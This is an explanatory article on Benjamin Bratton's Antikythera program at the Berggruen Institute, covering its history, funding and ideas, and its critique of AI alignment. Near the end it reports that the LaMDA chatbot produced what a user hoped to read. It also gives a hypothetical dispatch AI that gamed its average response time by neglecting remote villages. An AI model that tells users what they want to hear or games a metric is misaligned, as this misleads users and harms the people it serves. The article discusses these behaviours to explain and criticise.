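# Antikythera: Benjamin Bratton's program on planetary computation at the Berggruen Institute

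## How Antikythera was founded, how it works and what it has published

Antikythera is a think tank and design studio for the philosophy of computation, directed by the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton. It began in 2022 at the Berggruen Institute, a nonprofit research organization in Los Angeles. Its main subject is planetary computation, the worldwide system of sensors, satellites, cables, data centers and software, viewed as one infrastructure and as a means of knowing the Earth. People in the program write essays, make films and prototypes, hold private discussion days, and publish a journal and a book series with MIT Press. Since late 2025 Antikythera has called itself a research and development institute, and it now also seeks investors.

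Bratton teaches at the University of California, San Diego, where his professorship covers speculative design and the philosophy of technology, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Benjamin Bratton* page. He became known for *The Stack: On Software and Sovereignty* (2016), which describes planetary computation as an "accidental megastructure" that companies and states built piece by piece, without a master plan. He divides it into six layers: Earth, Cloud, City, Address, Interface and User. Much of Antikythera's vocabulary comes from that book.

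The program is named after the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device from roughly 200 BC that lay in a shipwreck until 1901. It modeled the motions of the sky and predicted eclipses decades ahead. The Berggruen Institute's launch press release called it the world's first known computer. In an October 2024 lecture at MIT, which Antikythera has published as an online transcript, Bratton more cautiously called it "probably apocryphally the first computer." The device interests him because it let people work out where they stood in relation to the sky, so in his view computing began with orientation as much as with arithmetic.

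Two terms from AI research recur in the program's work. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers, users or society intend. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using software tools.

### From Moscow to Los Angeles

Bratton traces Antikythera to Moscow. The Strelka Institute for Media, Architecture and Design opened there in 2009 with money from the Russian oligarch Alexander Mamut and guidance from the Dutch architect Rem Koolhaas, as The Architect's Newspaper reported in March 2022. Bratton succeeded Koolhaas as Strelka's program director in 2016, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Benjamin H. Bratton*. He and the architect Nicolay Boyadjiev then directed two think tanks there, The New Normal and The Terraforming.

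Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Strelka posted "No to war" that day and halted all its programs four days later, explaining in a statement that it could not carry on as usual while people were dying. Archinect's *Prominent Russian architectural school Strelka Institute suspends activities* (2022) includes the full statement. Bratton announced the suspension of The Terraforming on February 28. He told The Architect's Newspaper that administrators had received threats and that some alumni were under house arrest for taking part in opposition movements. He thought the school might never reopen, but that its work would "have to be revived under a different context."

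That context was Los Angeles. In October 2022 the Berggruen Institute announced that it would "incubate" Antikythera in partnership with One Project, a foundation whose board was chaired by the technologist Justin Rosenstein. *A New Philosophy Of Planetary Computation*, an interview with Bratton, gives the fullest early account of the program's aims, though a friendly one, since it ran in the institute's own magazine, Noema. The program had started a little earlier. Antikythera's list of events opens with a salon, its word for an invitation-only discussion day, in London in July 2022, though the press release dates the London salon to October.

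Boyadjiev came from Strelka to direct the studio. The two associate directors were Ben Cerveny, a technologist who ran the Foundation for Public Code in Amsterdam, and Stephanie Sherman, who directed a master's program in narrative environments at Central Saint Martins, the London art school.

### The launch themes

The institute announced five research themes:

- Synthetic intelligence: the long-term consequences of machine intelligence, seen mainly through language.
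- Hemispherical stacks: the geopolitics of separate, competing computing infrastructures.
- Recursive simulations: simulation as a way of gaining knowledge, from scientific models to virtual reality.
- Synthetic catallaxy: computational pricing, markets and economic planning. (Economists use "catallaxy" for the order that arises when many people trade.)
- Planetary sapience: the evolution of natural and artificial intelligence, and its part in keeping the planet livable.

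Two years later, at MIT in October 2024, Bratton presented four research areas under the heading of planetary computation. The economic theme, synthetic catallaxy, was no longer among them. The Berggruen Institute's *Antikythera* page lists the same four and counts planetary computation itself as a fifth.

By then the economic work had produced at least a salon in Mexico City in April 2023, which One Project co-hosted, and a studio project on the history of price. Bratton gave no reason in the lecture for dropping the theme. Of the five themes, it was the closest to One Project's interest in new forms of governance and economics, so it may have been dropped because that partnership weakened, but this is a guess.

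### The studio method

Most of the program's basic research happens in its studios. Bratton took the model from architecture schools, where people spend a term on hypothetical buildings, at some distance from paying clients, and can go back to first questions each time. He argues that people now expect software to organize them in space and time, as they once expected architecture to, but that software has no comparable place for experiments that nobody has to sell.

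Studio researchers apply through an open call, and the program funds them to work full time. The program began with more than 75 affiliate researchers, who take part in lectures, workshops and salons. The Berggruen Institute's *Call for researchers* (2022) named most of them, including the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, the astrophysicist Sara Walker and the Chinese science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan. It also listed Rosenstein and Raphael Arar, another member of One Project's staff.

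Teams respond to briefs that the program writes rather than bringing their own projects, and their membership changes from one brief to the next, according to TransArtists' *Berggruen Institute* listing for applicants. The studio kept the Strelka team's phased approach but dropped the postgraduate curriculum. Within a brief, the work alternates between analysis (seminars, reading, criticism) and invention (scenarios, films, prototypes), and each is meant to inform the other. On its studio page, Antikythera summarizes this in slogans such as "Diagnostic before Projective" and "Scenario-Driven rather than Solutionist."

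The program's most distinctive rule is that the ideal project leaves its makers unsure whether its coming true "would be the best thing in the world or the worst," as Bratton told Noema. He thinks utopian design expresses wishes and teaches little, while dystopian design mostly repeats criticisms that everyone already knows. In his view, a project that its makers cannot judge is more likely to hold something new. He compares such projects to the Greek *pharmakon*, a substance that is both remedy and poison.

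Planetary Counter-Simulation, from the first studio, fits the description well. It deals with states that simulate their rivals and try to corrupt their rivals' simulations of them. This could wreck a negotiation, or steady it if each side knows the other is guessing. The rule makes sense for choosing subjects but helps much less with judging results, because if nobody can call a project good or bad, it is hard to say that it failed.

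### Los Angeles in 2023 and London in 2024

The first studio, Planetary Computation, ran from February to June 2023 in the Bradbury Building in downtown Los Angeles. The call for applications had offered 15 to 18 places, with housing, travel and a stipend of $4,000 a month. Bratton said at MIT that 12 researchers came, and the studio page also credits 12 people across eight projects, most of whom worked on two. The organizers had planned to take the group to Mexico City and Seoul, but the later list of events has Beijing instead of Seoul.

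The eight projects covered most of the launch themes. Cloud Megaregionalization looked at regions that plan their economies around supplying the cloud, for example through mining or chip design. Autocatallaxy was about the history of price. Vivarium collected small simulated worlds for training and testing AI agents, and HAIID (human–AI interaction design) examined how interface design changes once machines can respond to social cues. The Ends of Science considered how AI might alter the foundations of scientific inquiry, and Xenoplex proposed an array of chemical and computational experiments on how life starts. The other two were Whole Earth Codec, about an AI model trained on ecological data, and Planetary Counter-Simulation.

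The second studio, Cognitive Infrastructures, was shorter and narrower than the first. It ran from June 21 to July 19, 2024, at Central Saint Martins in London, and focused on AI as it becomes part of ordinary infrastructure. Antikythera planned for 12 to 18 researchers in its *Cognitive infrastructures* call, and Antikythera (2025) later credited 15 by name. They worked in groups of three. Bratton spoke of "about a dozen papers," and the studio page lists ten projects. Organoid Array Computing explored using lab-grown tissue as a computer. Minimum Viable Interiority built game characters that each combine several interacting AI models, and Mutual Prediction in Human–AI Coevolution examined how people and AI systems adapt by anticipating each other.

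The one-month studio lists more projects than the five-month one, which suggests that the number of projects is a poor measure of output. The studios differed more in who the researchers worked with. Google DeepMind's offices are across the street from the London school, and Bratton said the studio collaborated with DeepMind a good deal. The London credits include a research engineer at DeepMind and a senior AI researcher at Google, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, was among the lecturers.

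Antikythera has not held a third studio of this kind. Its studio page, which includes an item from June 2026, lists only Los Angeles and London. Antikythera listed new "R&D units" in San Francisco and Tokyo as upcoming for 2026. The San Francisco unit, Agentworld, studies societies in which AI agents far outnumber people. Its visible activity in 2026 consisted of public lectures, a research brief and a call for papers.

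### The journal and the books

*Antikythera: Journal for the Philosophy of Planetary Computation* went online on May 9 and 10, 2025, in Venice, at the opening of *The Next Earth*, an exhibition that Antikythera and MIT's architecture school staged in a palazzo during the Architecture Biennale. Antikythera (2025) announced that the first release held 17 articles by twelve pairs of authors and designers. Each article is a web page with its own design that combines text with animation, sound and code, and a shared navigation layer connects the articles.

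In November 2025 the editors completed the first year's volume. The additions included an essay by the historian of science Peter Galison on a proposed space mission to photograph black holes, and a collection of short scenario fictions by eighteen writers about rival computing powers. The program also redesigns and republishes older texts that it considers precursors to its work, so the contributor list includes Alan Turing and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky.

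The journal is peer-reviewed and published by MIT Press, but people from the program edit it. Bratton is editor-in-chief, Sherman associate editor and Boyadjiev design editor. Five of the six people on the editorial board when the volume was complete had also written for it. That is not improper in a journal whose stated purpose is to build what its editors call a school of thought. But it means an article there shows the program's views and is weak evidence that outsiders share them.

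Antikythera planned a special issue on Agentworld to bring in a wider range of contributors. It opened submissions on June 25, 2026, to anyone with a 500-word proposal and a work sample, and promised in its *Agentworld* call to publish the first selection of articles in the fall. By mid-November the issue had not appeared in full, and Antikythera's homepage still listed it as forthcoming. Only one article, *The Superdark Factory*, had an identifier that seems to belong to the issue. It is dated September 8, 2026, and is about a factory that sets its own goals.

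The book series with MIT Press is smaller than it appears from the program's lists of books. The series began in September 2025 with *What Is Intelligence?* by Agüera y Arcas, who treats prediction as the basis of both intelligence and life. *What Is Life?* is the first chapter of the same work. It was published in a limited edition in the fall of 2024, according to the acknowledgments in *What Is Intelligence?*, and MIT Press now sells it too. Bratton said at MIT that a collection of the scenario fictions would follow in the series.

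The homepage also lists two books with different origins. Berggruen Press published *Accept All Cookies* (2025), a collection of more than a hundred aphorisms by Bratton. *The Stack* predates the program by six years, and MIT Press has published a tenth-anniversary edition with a new preface. Excluding these two, the series contained work by only one author as of mid-November 2026.

### From think tank to R&D institute

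By late November 2025 Antikythera was calling itself "an R&D institute for planetary computation and the evolution of intelligence," though a page on its site still used the older label, "think tank," in April 2026. Along with the new label, the program introduced a venture called Diffusion, which it was advertising across its site by December 2025.

Antikythera's *Diffusion* announcement describes a procedure that begins with an R&D unit forming a thesis about where a number of trends are heading. A research studio then explores the thesis without a fixed goal. After that, Development Fellows bring in projects that fit and prepare them for incubators or accelerators, which help young companies get started. Antikythera's role ends there. "We do not promise to make companies," it writes in the announcement; it offers ideas on which others might found them. Partners who fund a unit receive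 "tax-deductible, first-look access to venture-ready projects," according to Antikythera's partners page, which does not explain how a charitable deduction is compatible with early commercial access.

Diffusion also brings a more optimistic attitude to the program. In 2022 Bratton wanted projects that their makers could not judge as good or bad. The new venture is named after diffusionism, the view that cheap and widespread machine intelligence will be very good on balance. Someone can be hopeful about AI in general and unsure about a particular use of it, but that ambivalence will be harder to maintain in a studio whose backers are waiting to see what is ready for investment.

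Antikythera's tie to the Berggruen Institute is looser than it was at the launch, or at least less clear. Antikythera still describes the institute as its base and says it provides operational support and fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity receives and manages donations for a project. In November 2026 the institute's page *An institute exploring the ideas we need for our changing world* listed Antikythera among programs it has incubated, alongside others such as Future Humans and Renovating Democracy. That wording could describe a program that has left or one that is still there. An earlier Berggruen program, Transformations of the Human, became a separate nonprofit in 2021, which the institute announced as a graduation.

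Antikythera also has close ties to Google, so it argues about how societies should receive AI while working closely with people who build it. Bratton is a visiting faculty researcher in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence group, according to the Wikipedia copy, which is weak support for the claim. Other ties are better supported. Antikythera lists the group as a partner, and the Poggio Lab at MIT says Agüera y Arcas founded it. He is also the book series' first author, a member of the journal's board and a frequent co-author of Bratton's.

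### Who pays

The clearest public record of Antikythera's funding is a tax return, reproduced by the data site Siviq, in which One Project reported a grant of 950,000 dollars to the Berggruen Institute for "exploring speculative governance and economics." The return does not mention Antikythera, but the money very probably went there. The grant is dated August 2, 2022, two months before the launch, One Project publicly supported the studio, and Berggruen had spent the whole sum by the time of its reports in 2023. The grant made up about three quarters of One Project's giving that year. By comparison, stipends for twelve researchers over five months would have totaled 240,000 dollars at the advertised rate, before housing and travel.

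Granted AI's *Berggruen Institute* page, which compiles the institute's filings, lists expenses of $2.3 million for Antikythera and $1.8 million for Noema, but does not make clear which year the figures cover. According to ProPublica's *Berggruen Institute* record, the institute spent $18.8 million in total in 2023. If the Antikythera figure is for the same year, the program accounted for about an eighth of that spending.

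Much less information is available about funding in the later years. The journal lists the Berggruen Institute as its only supporter. Antikythera names more than a dozen partners, including Google DeepMind, the MIT Media Lab and the Long Now Foundation, but does not say which of them contributed money or how much. When it announced Diffusion, it named no investors and gave no amount.

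## Planetary computation: simulations, rival infrastructures and the evolution of intelligence

Bratton uses "planetary computation" in two senses. The narrower sense refers to the worldwide computing infrastructure that people began building in the mid-20th century. Railroads and telephone cables had already linked continents, Bratton told Noema at the launch, but the newer system also structures the information it carries. In the wider sense, computation also occurs in nature. He argues that people discovered it as much as they invented it, because living things processed information long before people built machines to do it.

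The term's narrow sense refers to something definite that has owners and electricity costs, while its wide sense covers nearly everything. Some of the program's boldest claims depend on switching from one sense to the other.

### A phone payment in six layers

Suppose a customer taps her phone on a café's card reader. In the terms of *The Stack*, she is the User. Bratton defines a User by its position in the system, so a program that reorders milk for the café would also count. The Interface is the phone's screen and the reader's display, which show her what she can do. The Address layer gives an identity to everything that has to send or receive a message, here the phone, the reader, her account and the café's. The City layer is the café, the street and the nearby cell tower. In the Cloud, servers belonging to a payment network and a bank check her account and approve the sale, and the approval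 travels back up to her screen, all within a second or two. The Earth layer supplies the electricity and the metals.

Bratton calls the megastructure "accidental" because phone makers, banks and telecom engineers each built parts of it for their own reasons. His six-layer model draws attention to the Cloud layer, where private companies now do things that people used to expect of states, such as vouching for someone's identity. But the model is a scheme for interpretation, without the rules engineers use to specify exactly what each layer of a network passes to the next.

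### Existential technology and the climate argument

Bratton thinks computation is both an instrumental and an existential technology, a distinction he takes from the Polish science-fiction writer Stanislaw Lem, whose *Summa Technologiae* (1964) is one of the program's main inspirations. An instrumental technology matters for what it does as a tool, while an existential technology matters most for what it reveals about the world. In *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation*, a talk at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, Bratton (2025) gave the bulldozer as an example of the first and the telescope as an example of the second.

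He also says that people use their model of the world to build an existential technology, then learn from it that the model was wrong. Galileo's telescope, for example, disproved the belief that everything circles the Earth. Borrowing Freud's idea that such discoveries wound human self-importance, Bratton calls them "Copernican traumas," but he regards them as achievements.

Bratton's most striking example is the first picture of a black hole. "The planet itself took the picture," he said in the MIT lecture, according to Antikythera's transcript. A telescope needs a wider dish to see finer detail, so astronomers linked radio telescopes on several continents into one dish nearly the size of the Earth and used the planet's rotation to fill in the image. They knew what to look for because physicists had already simulated a black hole.

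Climate science is the most important example. Nobody can perceive the climate directly, since it is a pattern over decades and across the whole globe. Scientists know it through sensors, satellites and ice cores, and above all through supercomputer models of its past and future. Bratton argues that climate change could not have become an established fact without this infrastructure. He therefore sees climate politics as mobilizing against a future that people know from a simulation.

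The history supports only part of this, because the basic discoveries about global warming did not need a supercomputer. John Tyndall showed in his laboratory around 1860 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out by hand that doubling the amount in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, used weather station records to argue that the world was already getting warmer, partly because people were burning fuel. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958 and soon showed that it was rising. By 1965 scientific advisers were warning President Lyndon Johnson about the rise.

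Computers then made the knowledge far more precise. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald modeled the atmosphere as a single column of air and calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause a little over 2 degrees of warming. Later models helped scientists estimate how fast the warming would come, where it would be worst and how much of it people had caused. The historian Paul Edwards argues in *A Vast Machine* (2010) that even global temperature records depend on models, because researchers have to reconcile different instruments and fill gaps. This gives Bratton some further support, although physics and measurement still came first. His argument is stronger about politics, since the targets and deadlines that governments now argue over come largely from computer models.

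### Recursive simulation

A recursive simulation is a computer model whose results change how people act on the system being modeled. If a projection of high emissions frightens governments into cutting them, the projection will be wrong, but not because the model was flawed. Climate scientists deal with this by running scenarios, each describing what would happen if emissions followed a certain path.

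Bratton extends the idea to government in general. He argues that complex systems govern themselves by anticipating their own future state, and that computers now do much of the anticipating. His everyday example is an airport gate, where a traveler gets through if her data profile passes the system's check, even though the officer seems to be the one judging her.

He also points out that the same technology both reveals things people could not otherwise know and produces convincing illusions. The program calls the resulting worry "simulation anxiety," in which people become less sure whether something is a simulation the more often they ask.

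The Whole Earth Codec, from the 2023 studio, is a proposal for a useful simulation. Antikythera's *2024 Research Studio, CSM, London* page describes it as a massive model, trained on many types of ecological data, "allowing the planet to observe itself." It would be a foundation model, a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks, as they do with language models. A codec is a device or program that compresses data and restores it.

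The loop would close once people acted on the model's output. If it predicted that a fishery was about to collapse and regulators closed the fishery, the next year's data would show the effects of the closure. Anyone retraining the model would then have to separate changes caused by its prediction from other changes in the sea. A more basic difficulty is that sensors are unevenly distributed, so the model would cover North Atlantic shipping lanes better than most of the deep ocean.

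### Hemispherical stacks

In a 2018 essay on hemispherical stacks, Bratton described planetary computation as already splitting into rival systems. In his account, powers can compete at each layer of the Stack, as they do when they restrict chips, block apps, propose new internet address systems or favor their own cloud platforms. Companies in China, for example, mostly rent servers from Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent, while American ones use Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Antikythera adds that states now claim sovereignty over data "and more importantly the right to model it."

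Chips are the best test of the idea because the data on them are fairly good. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening the rules in 2023 and April 2025 before partly loosening them later that year. Huawei lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, and now has its Ascend chips made through a separate supply chain, as Bratton's theory would predict. But Ascend chips were only about 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

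The split is also very uneven. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, which draws on customs records and production data. Epoch AI also estimates, with wide uncertainty, that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, which would be around a third of the country's total.

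Bratton said at MIT that the division of geopolitics into several powers and the division of computation are "the same thing." This seems too neat given the chip trade. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and two South Korean companies and one American company make most of the specialized memory. The American stack depends on allies with their own interests, and "hemisphere" suggests a balance between the two sides that does not exist, at least in hardware.

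Planetary Counter-Simulation is a studio project about states that corrupt each other's simulations. For instance, a government that knew a rival was estimating its grain harvest from satellite images might disguise its fields. The rival might then discount even accurate images. One of the four people credited on the project is listed as a strategy advisor at Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth from satellites.

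In November 2025 the journal published scenario fictions on the same subject. The program uses the term for a mix of science fiction and scenario planning, in which organizations write out several possible futures. Bratton hopes to gather hundreds of these stories into a mosaic that gives some sense of where things are going. A large collection could turn up possibilities that planners had missed, but it could not show which were likely, because writers choose scenarios that are interesting and nobody assigns them probabilities.

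Synthetic catallaxy, the theme Antikythera later dropped, covered automation's effects on the economy, prices that include harm to third parties, and the return of economic planning with the help of computers. The Autocatallaxy project treated the history of price as a family tree of evolving and branching ways to discover prices.

### How fast the system is growing

In its announcement of Diffusion, Antikythera estimated that all the computers on Earth can perform about 10²¹ operations per second. It forecast that this capacity would grow tenfold within a decade and a hundredfold within two if current trends held, and added that growth "will probably be faster." Tenfold growth in a decade is about 26% a year, or a doubling about every three years.

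The starting figure looks low, depending on what counts as an operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says an H100 can in principle perform 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format much AI now uses. Multiplying the two gives about 3 × 10²² operations per second, thirty times Antikythera's total for every computer in the world. With more precise 32-bit numbers, an H100 can perform about 67 trillion operations per second, and the same stock comes to roughly 10²¹, which matches Antikythera's total. Antikythera may have counted that way, but it doesn't show the calculation.

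The growth rate is harder to defend. Epoch AI found that total capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would mean a tenfold increase in about two years. More recently, the capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grew at that slower rate, it would increase tenfold in two and a half years and a hundredfold in five.

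Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* makes clear that these figures cover only dedicated AI chips, while Antikythera also counts phones, laptops and all other computing devices. Even if AI chips provided only a tenth of the world's computing power today and the rest stopped growing, 2.5-fold annual growth in AI chips would raise the total tenfold in about five years. Shortages of electricity or memory chips could slow this growth considerably. Still, the program asks people to plan for a world with a hundred times more computing power, and its timetable may put that world many years too late.

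### Planetary sapience and the paradox of intelligence

The remaining theme is planetary sapience, the idea that intelligence able to understand its own planet is a product of that planet's evolution. As Bratton puts it, the Earth folded its matter into brains over billions of years, and the brains worked out how old the Earth was and how its climate behaved. More recently, people have folded metal and rock into chips that can do some of the same things. Bratton draws here on Vladimir Vernadsky, who treated the growth of intelligence as a geological process.

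Bratton sees a paradox in humans coming to understand their effect on the planet at about the time it became dangerous. The same industrial and scientific growth led to both. At MIT he said that "we woke up in a house on fire" and that it is on fire because we woke up. Intelligence clearly helps a species in the short run, but in the long run it may destroy the conditions it depends on. Bratton asks what conditions would keep it adaptive for longer, and answers that people will have to create most of them artificially without being able to control all the consequences.

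This question is sensible, and it does not depend on treating the planet as an agent. Bratton often writes as if it were one, as when he calls intelligence something that a planet does. Around 1980, Richard Dawkins and W. Ford Doolittle made a relevant objection to James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life helps keep the Earth habitable. They objected that natural selection works on populations whose members reproduce and vary. The Earth has no offspring and no competitors, so selection cannot have shaped it as a whole to think or to survive. One can still make the more ordinary claim that intelligence evolved on Earth and now affects all of it.

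### From chemistry to AI

Bratton fits AI into this history with a chain in which each step serves as a scaffold for the next:

1. Some molecules are stable and can copy themselves, so selection begins in chemistry, before there is life.
2. Life emerges as systems that use their surroundings to reproduce themselves. The technical word is autopoiesis, or self-making.
3. Living things that also make things outside themselves can capture more energy and matter, and so reproduce better. This is allopoiesis, the making of something else.
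4. Doing this well takes foresight and coordination, which favors complex intelligence.
5. Symbolic language lets intelligent creatures share abstract ideas and store them.
6. AI models learn from the huge record that language leaves behind.

Artificialization belongs to the third step. It is the process by which living things remake their surroundings, as a beaver does with a dam, and biologists study much the same thing as niche construction. The transcript of the MIT lecture reads "autopoiesis is what we mean by artificialization," but this is very probably a slip. The sentence only makes sense with "allopoiesis," which Bratton had just introduced as the making of external things, and he connected artificialization with allopoiesis in the Long Now talk three months later.

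From this he concludes that AI is "the artificialization of artificialization." Human intelligence let people remake the world, and now they are making that intelligence artificially as well. He expects the process to continue, with AI changing language and becoming a scaffold for something else.

Bratton called the chain a napkin sketch and told the MIT audience that it was not science. His caution is justified, because being able to trace the steps that led to AI in hindsight does not show that any of them was likely. Bacteria, for example, have reproduced for more than three billion years without planning anything. The step from language to AI has the best support, since today's leading models grew out of training on text. But engineers chose that training, and although companies and markets select among the results, this is not natural selection.

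### Programs that begin to copy themselves

The program draws on two lines of scientific work to support the early part of the chain. One is an experiment that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google published in 2024 as *Computational Life*. He uses it in *What Is Intelligence?* to argue that life is computational from the start.

The experiment begins with a "soup" of random strings, each 64 bytes long. A byte can take 256 values, and Agüera y Arcas and Manyika's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* describes a version in which eight of those values are instructions in a minimal programming language. The computer picks two strings at random, joins them and runs the result as a program, which can overwrite parts of either string. It then separates the strings and puts them back. Nobody sets a goal or rewards any outcome. For a long time little seems to happen,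 but after a few million interactions, strings that copy themselves appear and quickly take over.

The main setup in the 2024 paper had 131,072 strings, and self-copying programs arose within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of runs. They arose even without random mutation, so interactions between the strings were enough to produce them. They did not arise in the team's trials with another simple language, SUBLEQ.

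This is good evidence that self-copying can start without a designer aiming for it. It is weaker evidence about the origin of life, because the researchers supplied a working computer and a language with instructions for copying bytes, neither of which existed in early chemistry. Agüera y Arcas considers the self-copying programs alive. Bratton makes the weaker claim that they at least blur the boundary between life and computation.

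Agüera y Arcas and Manyika also rely on the mathematician John von Neumann's 1951 argument that a complex organism can reproduce only if it contains instructions for building itself, a machine that carries them out and a way of copying them. Biologists later found that cells work much like this, with DNA as the instructions. The two Google executives conclude that living things necessarily compute. That may be right for cells, but self-copying alone requires much less. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton built a simple pattern that reproduces itself but cannot perform general-purpose computation.

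We can infer little about current AI from this. The strings in the soup copy themselves and solve no other problem, whereas language models are trained by correcting their errors on vast amounts of text.

### Assembly theory

The other support is assembly theory, which Sara Walker, an affiliate researcher with the program, developed with the chemist Lee Cronin. Its central measure, the assembly index, is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts, reusing anything already built. The word BANANA has an index of 4, because N and A make NA, two copies of NA make NANA, B and A make BA, and BA and NANA make BANANA. Adding one letter at a time would take five steps.

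The theory combines this index with the number of copies of an object. Chance might produce one very complicated molecule, but it is unlikely to produce the same one in great numbers. Many copies of an object with a high index therefore suggest that some process selected for it. In 2021 Cronin, Walker and colleagues tested about a hundred molecules and samples from living and nonliving sources, and found indexes above roughly 15 only in things that life had produced.

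Hector Zenil and colleagues replied in 2024 that there was little new in this. They argued that the assembly index amounts to a form of data compression, since both work by finding repeated parts, and that standard compression methods separate living from nonliving samples at least as well. They also denied that the theory explains selection. In a separate objection that year, Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated that some mineral structures could have indexes well above 15 without being produced by living things.

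Walker, Cronin and others responded to the compression argument by showing cases in which the index and the compression measures rank objects differently. They also proved that computing the exact index is much harder than running the usual compression methods, and stressed that chemists can measure it in real molecules. So the index is not simply a form of compression, but this does not establish that it detects life any better than compression does, which was Zenil's more practical complaint.

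The dispute over assembly theory has limited bearing on Bratton's argument. He takes from the theory the idea that selection starts in chemistry and that complex things carry a record of the simpler things they needed. A chip would have an enormous assembly index, which would show that it had a long history behind it, but not whether it was intelligent or what would come next.

### Ownership, labor and power

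A planetary point of view can obscure who owns things. When Bratton says that the planet took a picture of a black hole, he leaves out more than 200 researchers and the governments that paid them. Kate Crawford makes the general case for looking at such details in *Atlas of AI* (2021), tracing AI back to lithium mines, warehouse workers and people who label data for low pay. Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

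In 2022 Bratton complained that companies had rushed to build planetary computation and make money from it in the quickest ways, such as advertising. The result, he told Noema, "isn't the technological and infrastructural stack we really want or need." His "planet" is also partly meant to lower humanity's opinion of itself. He describes people as small creatures who assembled the telescope on the Earth's behalf, a description that does not address wages or shareholders.

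Bratton is more optimistic about concentration than his critics would be. At the Long Now Foundation he called centralization a serious issue, then suggested that AI may be democratizing because anyone can rent this means of production for a monthly fee. Cheap access matters, especially to people who could never have hired a programmer or a lawyer. But subscribers don't own the means of production. The company can raise the price, change the model or close the account, and five firms own a growing share of the machines.

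## Synthetic intelligence and the objection to making AI in the human image

In Bratton's account of evolution, human thought has no special position. If the Earth first produced intelligence in brains and now produces some of it in chips, it is odd to judge the chips by how closely they resemble people. His criticism of AI alignment starts from this argument.

Antikythera prefers to call AI "synthetic intelligence." Its *Synthetic Intelligence* page defines the term as "artificially-composed intelligent systems that do and do not correspond to Humanism's traditions," which covers every artificial intelligent system. Antikythera is clearer on its studio page, where it rejects the idea of AI as an imitation of the human and proposes to begin with what machine intelligence could become. The philosopher John Haugeland suggested the same name in 1985, explaining that an imitation diamond only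 looks like diamond, while a synthetic one is real diamond that somebody made. Using the name therefore assumes that machines can have real intelligence, which some critics deny.

### Turing's test and a chatbot at Google

Bratton thinks the human standard for AI comes from a misreading of Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing proposed an imitation game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Bratton reads passing the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, so a machine that passes should be called intelligent. He argues that popular culture turned it into a necessary condition, so that a machine cannot count as intelligent unless it thinks the way people believe they think.

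Bratton is right about Turing, who conceded that a machine might do something worth calling thinking but "very different from what a man does." His claim about popular culture is weaker, because once chatbots became fluent, people argued at least as much about whether passing the Turing test was enough, and many concluded that it wasn't.

In 2022 Google put the engineer Blake Lemoine on leave after he published conversations with its chatbot LaMDA that he took as evidence that it was conscious. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who had evaluated Lemoine's claims for Google and so was not a neutral party, rejected his conclusion in *The Model Is The Message*. But they also thought the usual dismissals overlooked what LaMDA could do. It was very good at producing what Lemoine hoped to read, and they argued that this required a model of what he thought of it, which would be a real ability whether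 or not LaMDA felt anything.

They argued more generally that "reality has outpaced the available language," so philosophers needed new terms. They also warned against "premature ontologization," or mistaking a technology's first uses for its nature.

The essay lists seven problems that language models would bring, and researchers soon tested one of them, the "Ouroboros" problem, which arises when developers train new models on text that older models wrote. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that language models retrained repeatedly on their own output lose rare material and eventually produce nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original human data in the training data prevents this collapse.

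### The argument of "After Alignment"

Bratton turned these ideas against alignment in "After Alignment," a lecture at Central Saint Martins in London on June 28, 2023. In the announcement, e-flux's *After Alignment* (2023), his question is "What should align with what?" His answer comes to roughly this:

1. Human values differ, and many of them are bad.
2. Making AI more like people therefore doesn't guarantee good results.
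3. AI can teach people what thinking is, including things that contradict their picture of themselves.
4. So aligning AI to that picture is the wrong general goal.

Bratton hardly argues for the first premise. "I mean, have you met humans?" he asked another London audience a year later, according to Antikythera's transcript. But people who work on alignment routinely discuss disagreement about values. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

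Bratton also has to choose among human values. He wants to orient AI toward "viable planetary futures," which is itself a contested human value, since people disagree about who and what should flourish on a viable planet. His premise is still a good reason not to treat today's majority opinion as final.

The second premise is true, but alignment doesn't normally mean resemblance. Under Paul Christiano's influential 2018 definition, an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. In a large survey first posted in 2023 and since updated, Jiaming Ji and colleagues describe the aim as making AI behave in line with human intentions and values. They divide this aim into robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. A program that dispatches ambulances could meet all four while working nothing like a human mind. It would be misaligned if it neglected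 remote villages to improve its average response time, even if it sounded human.

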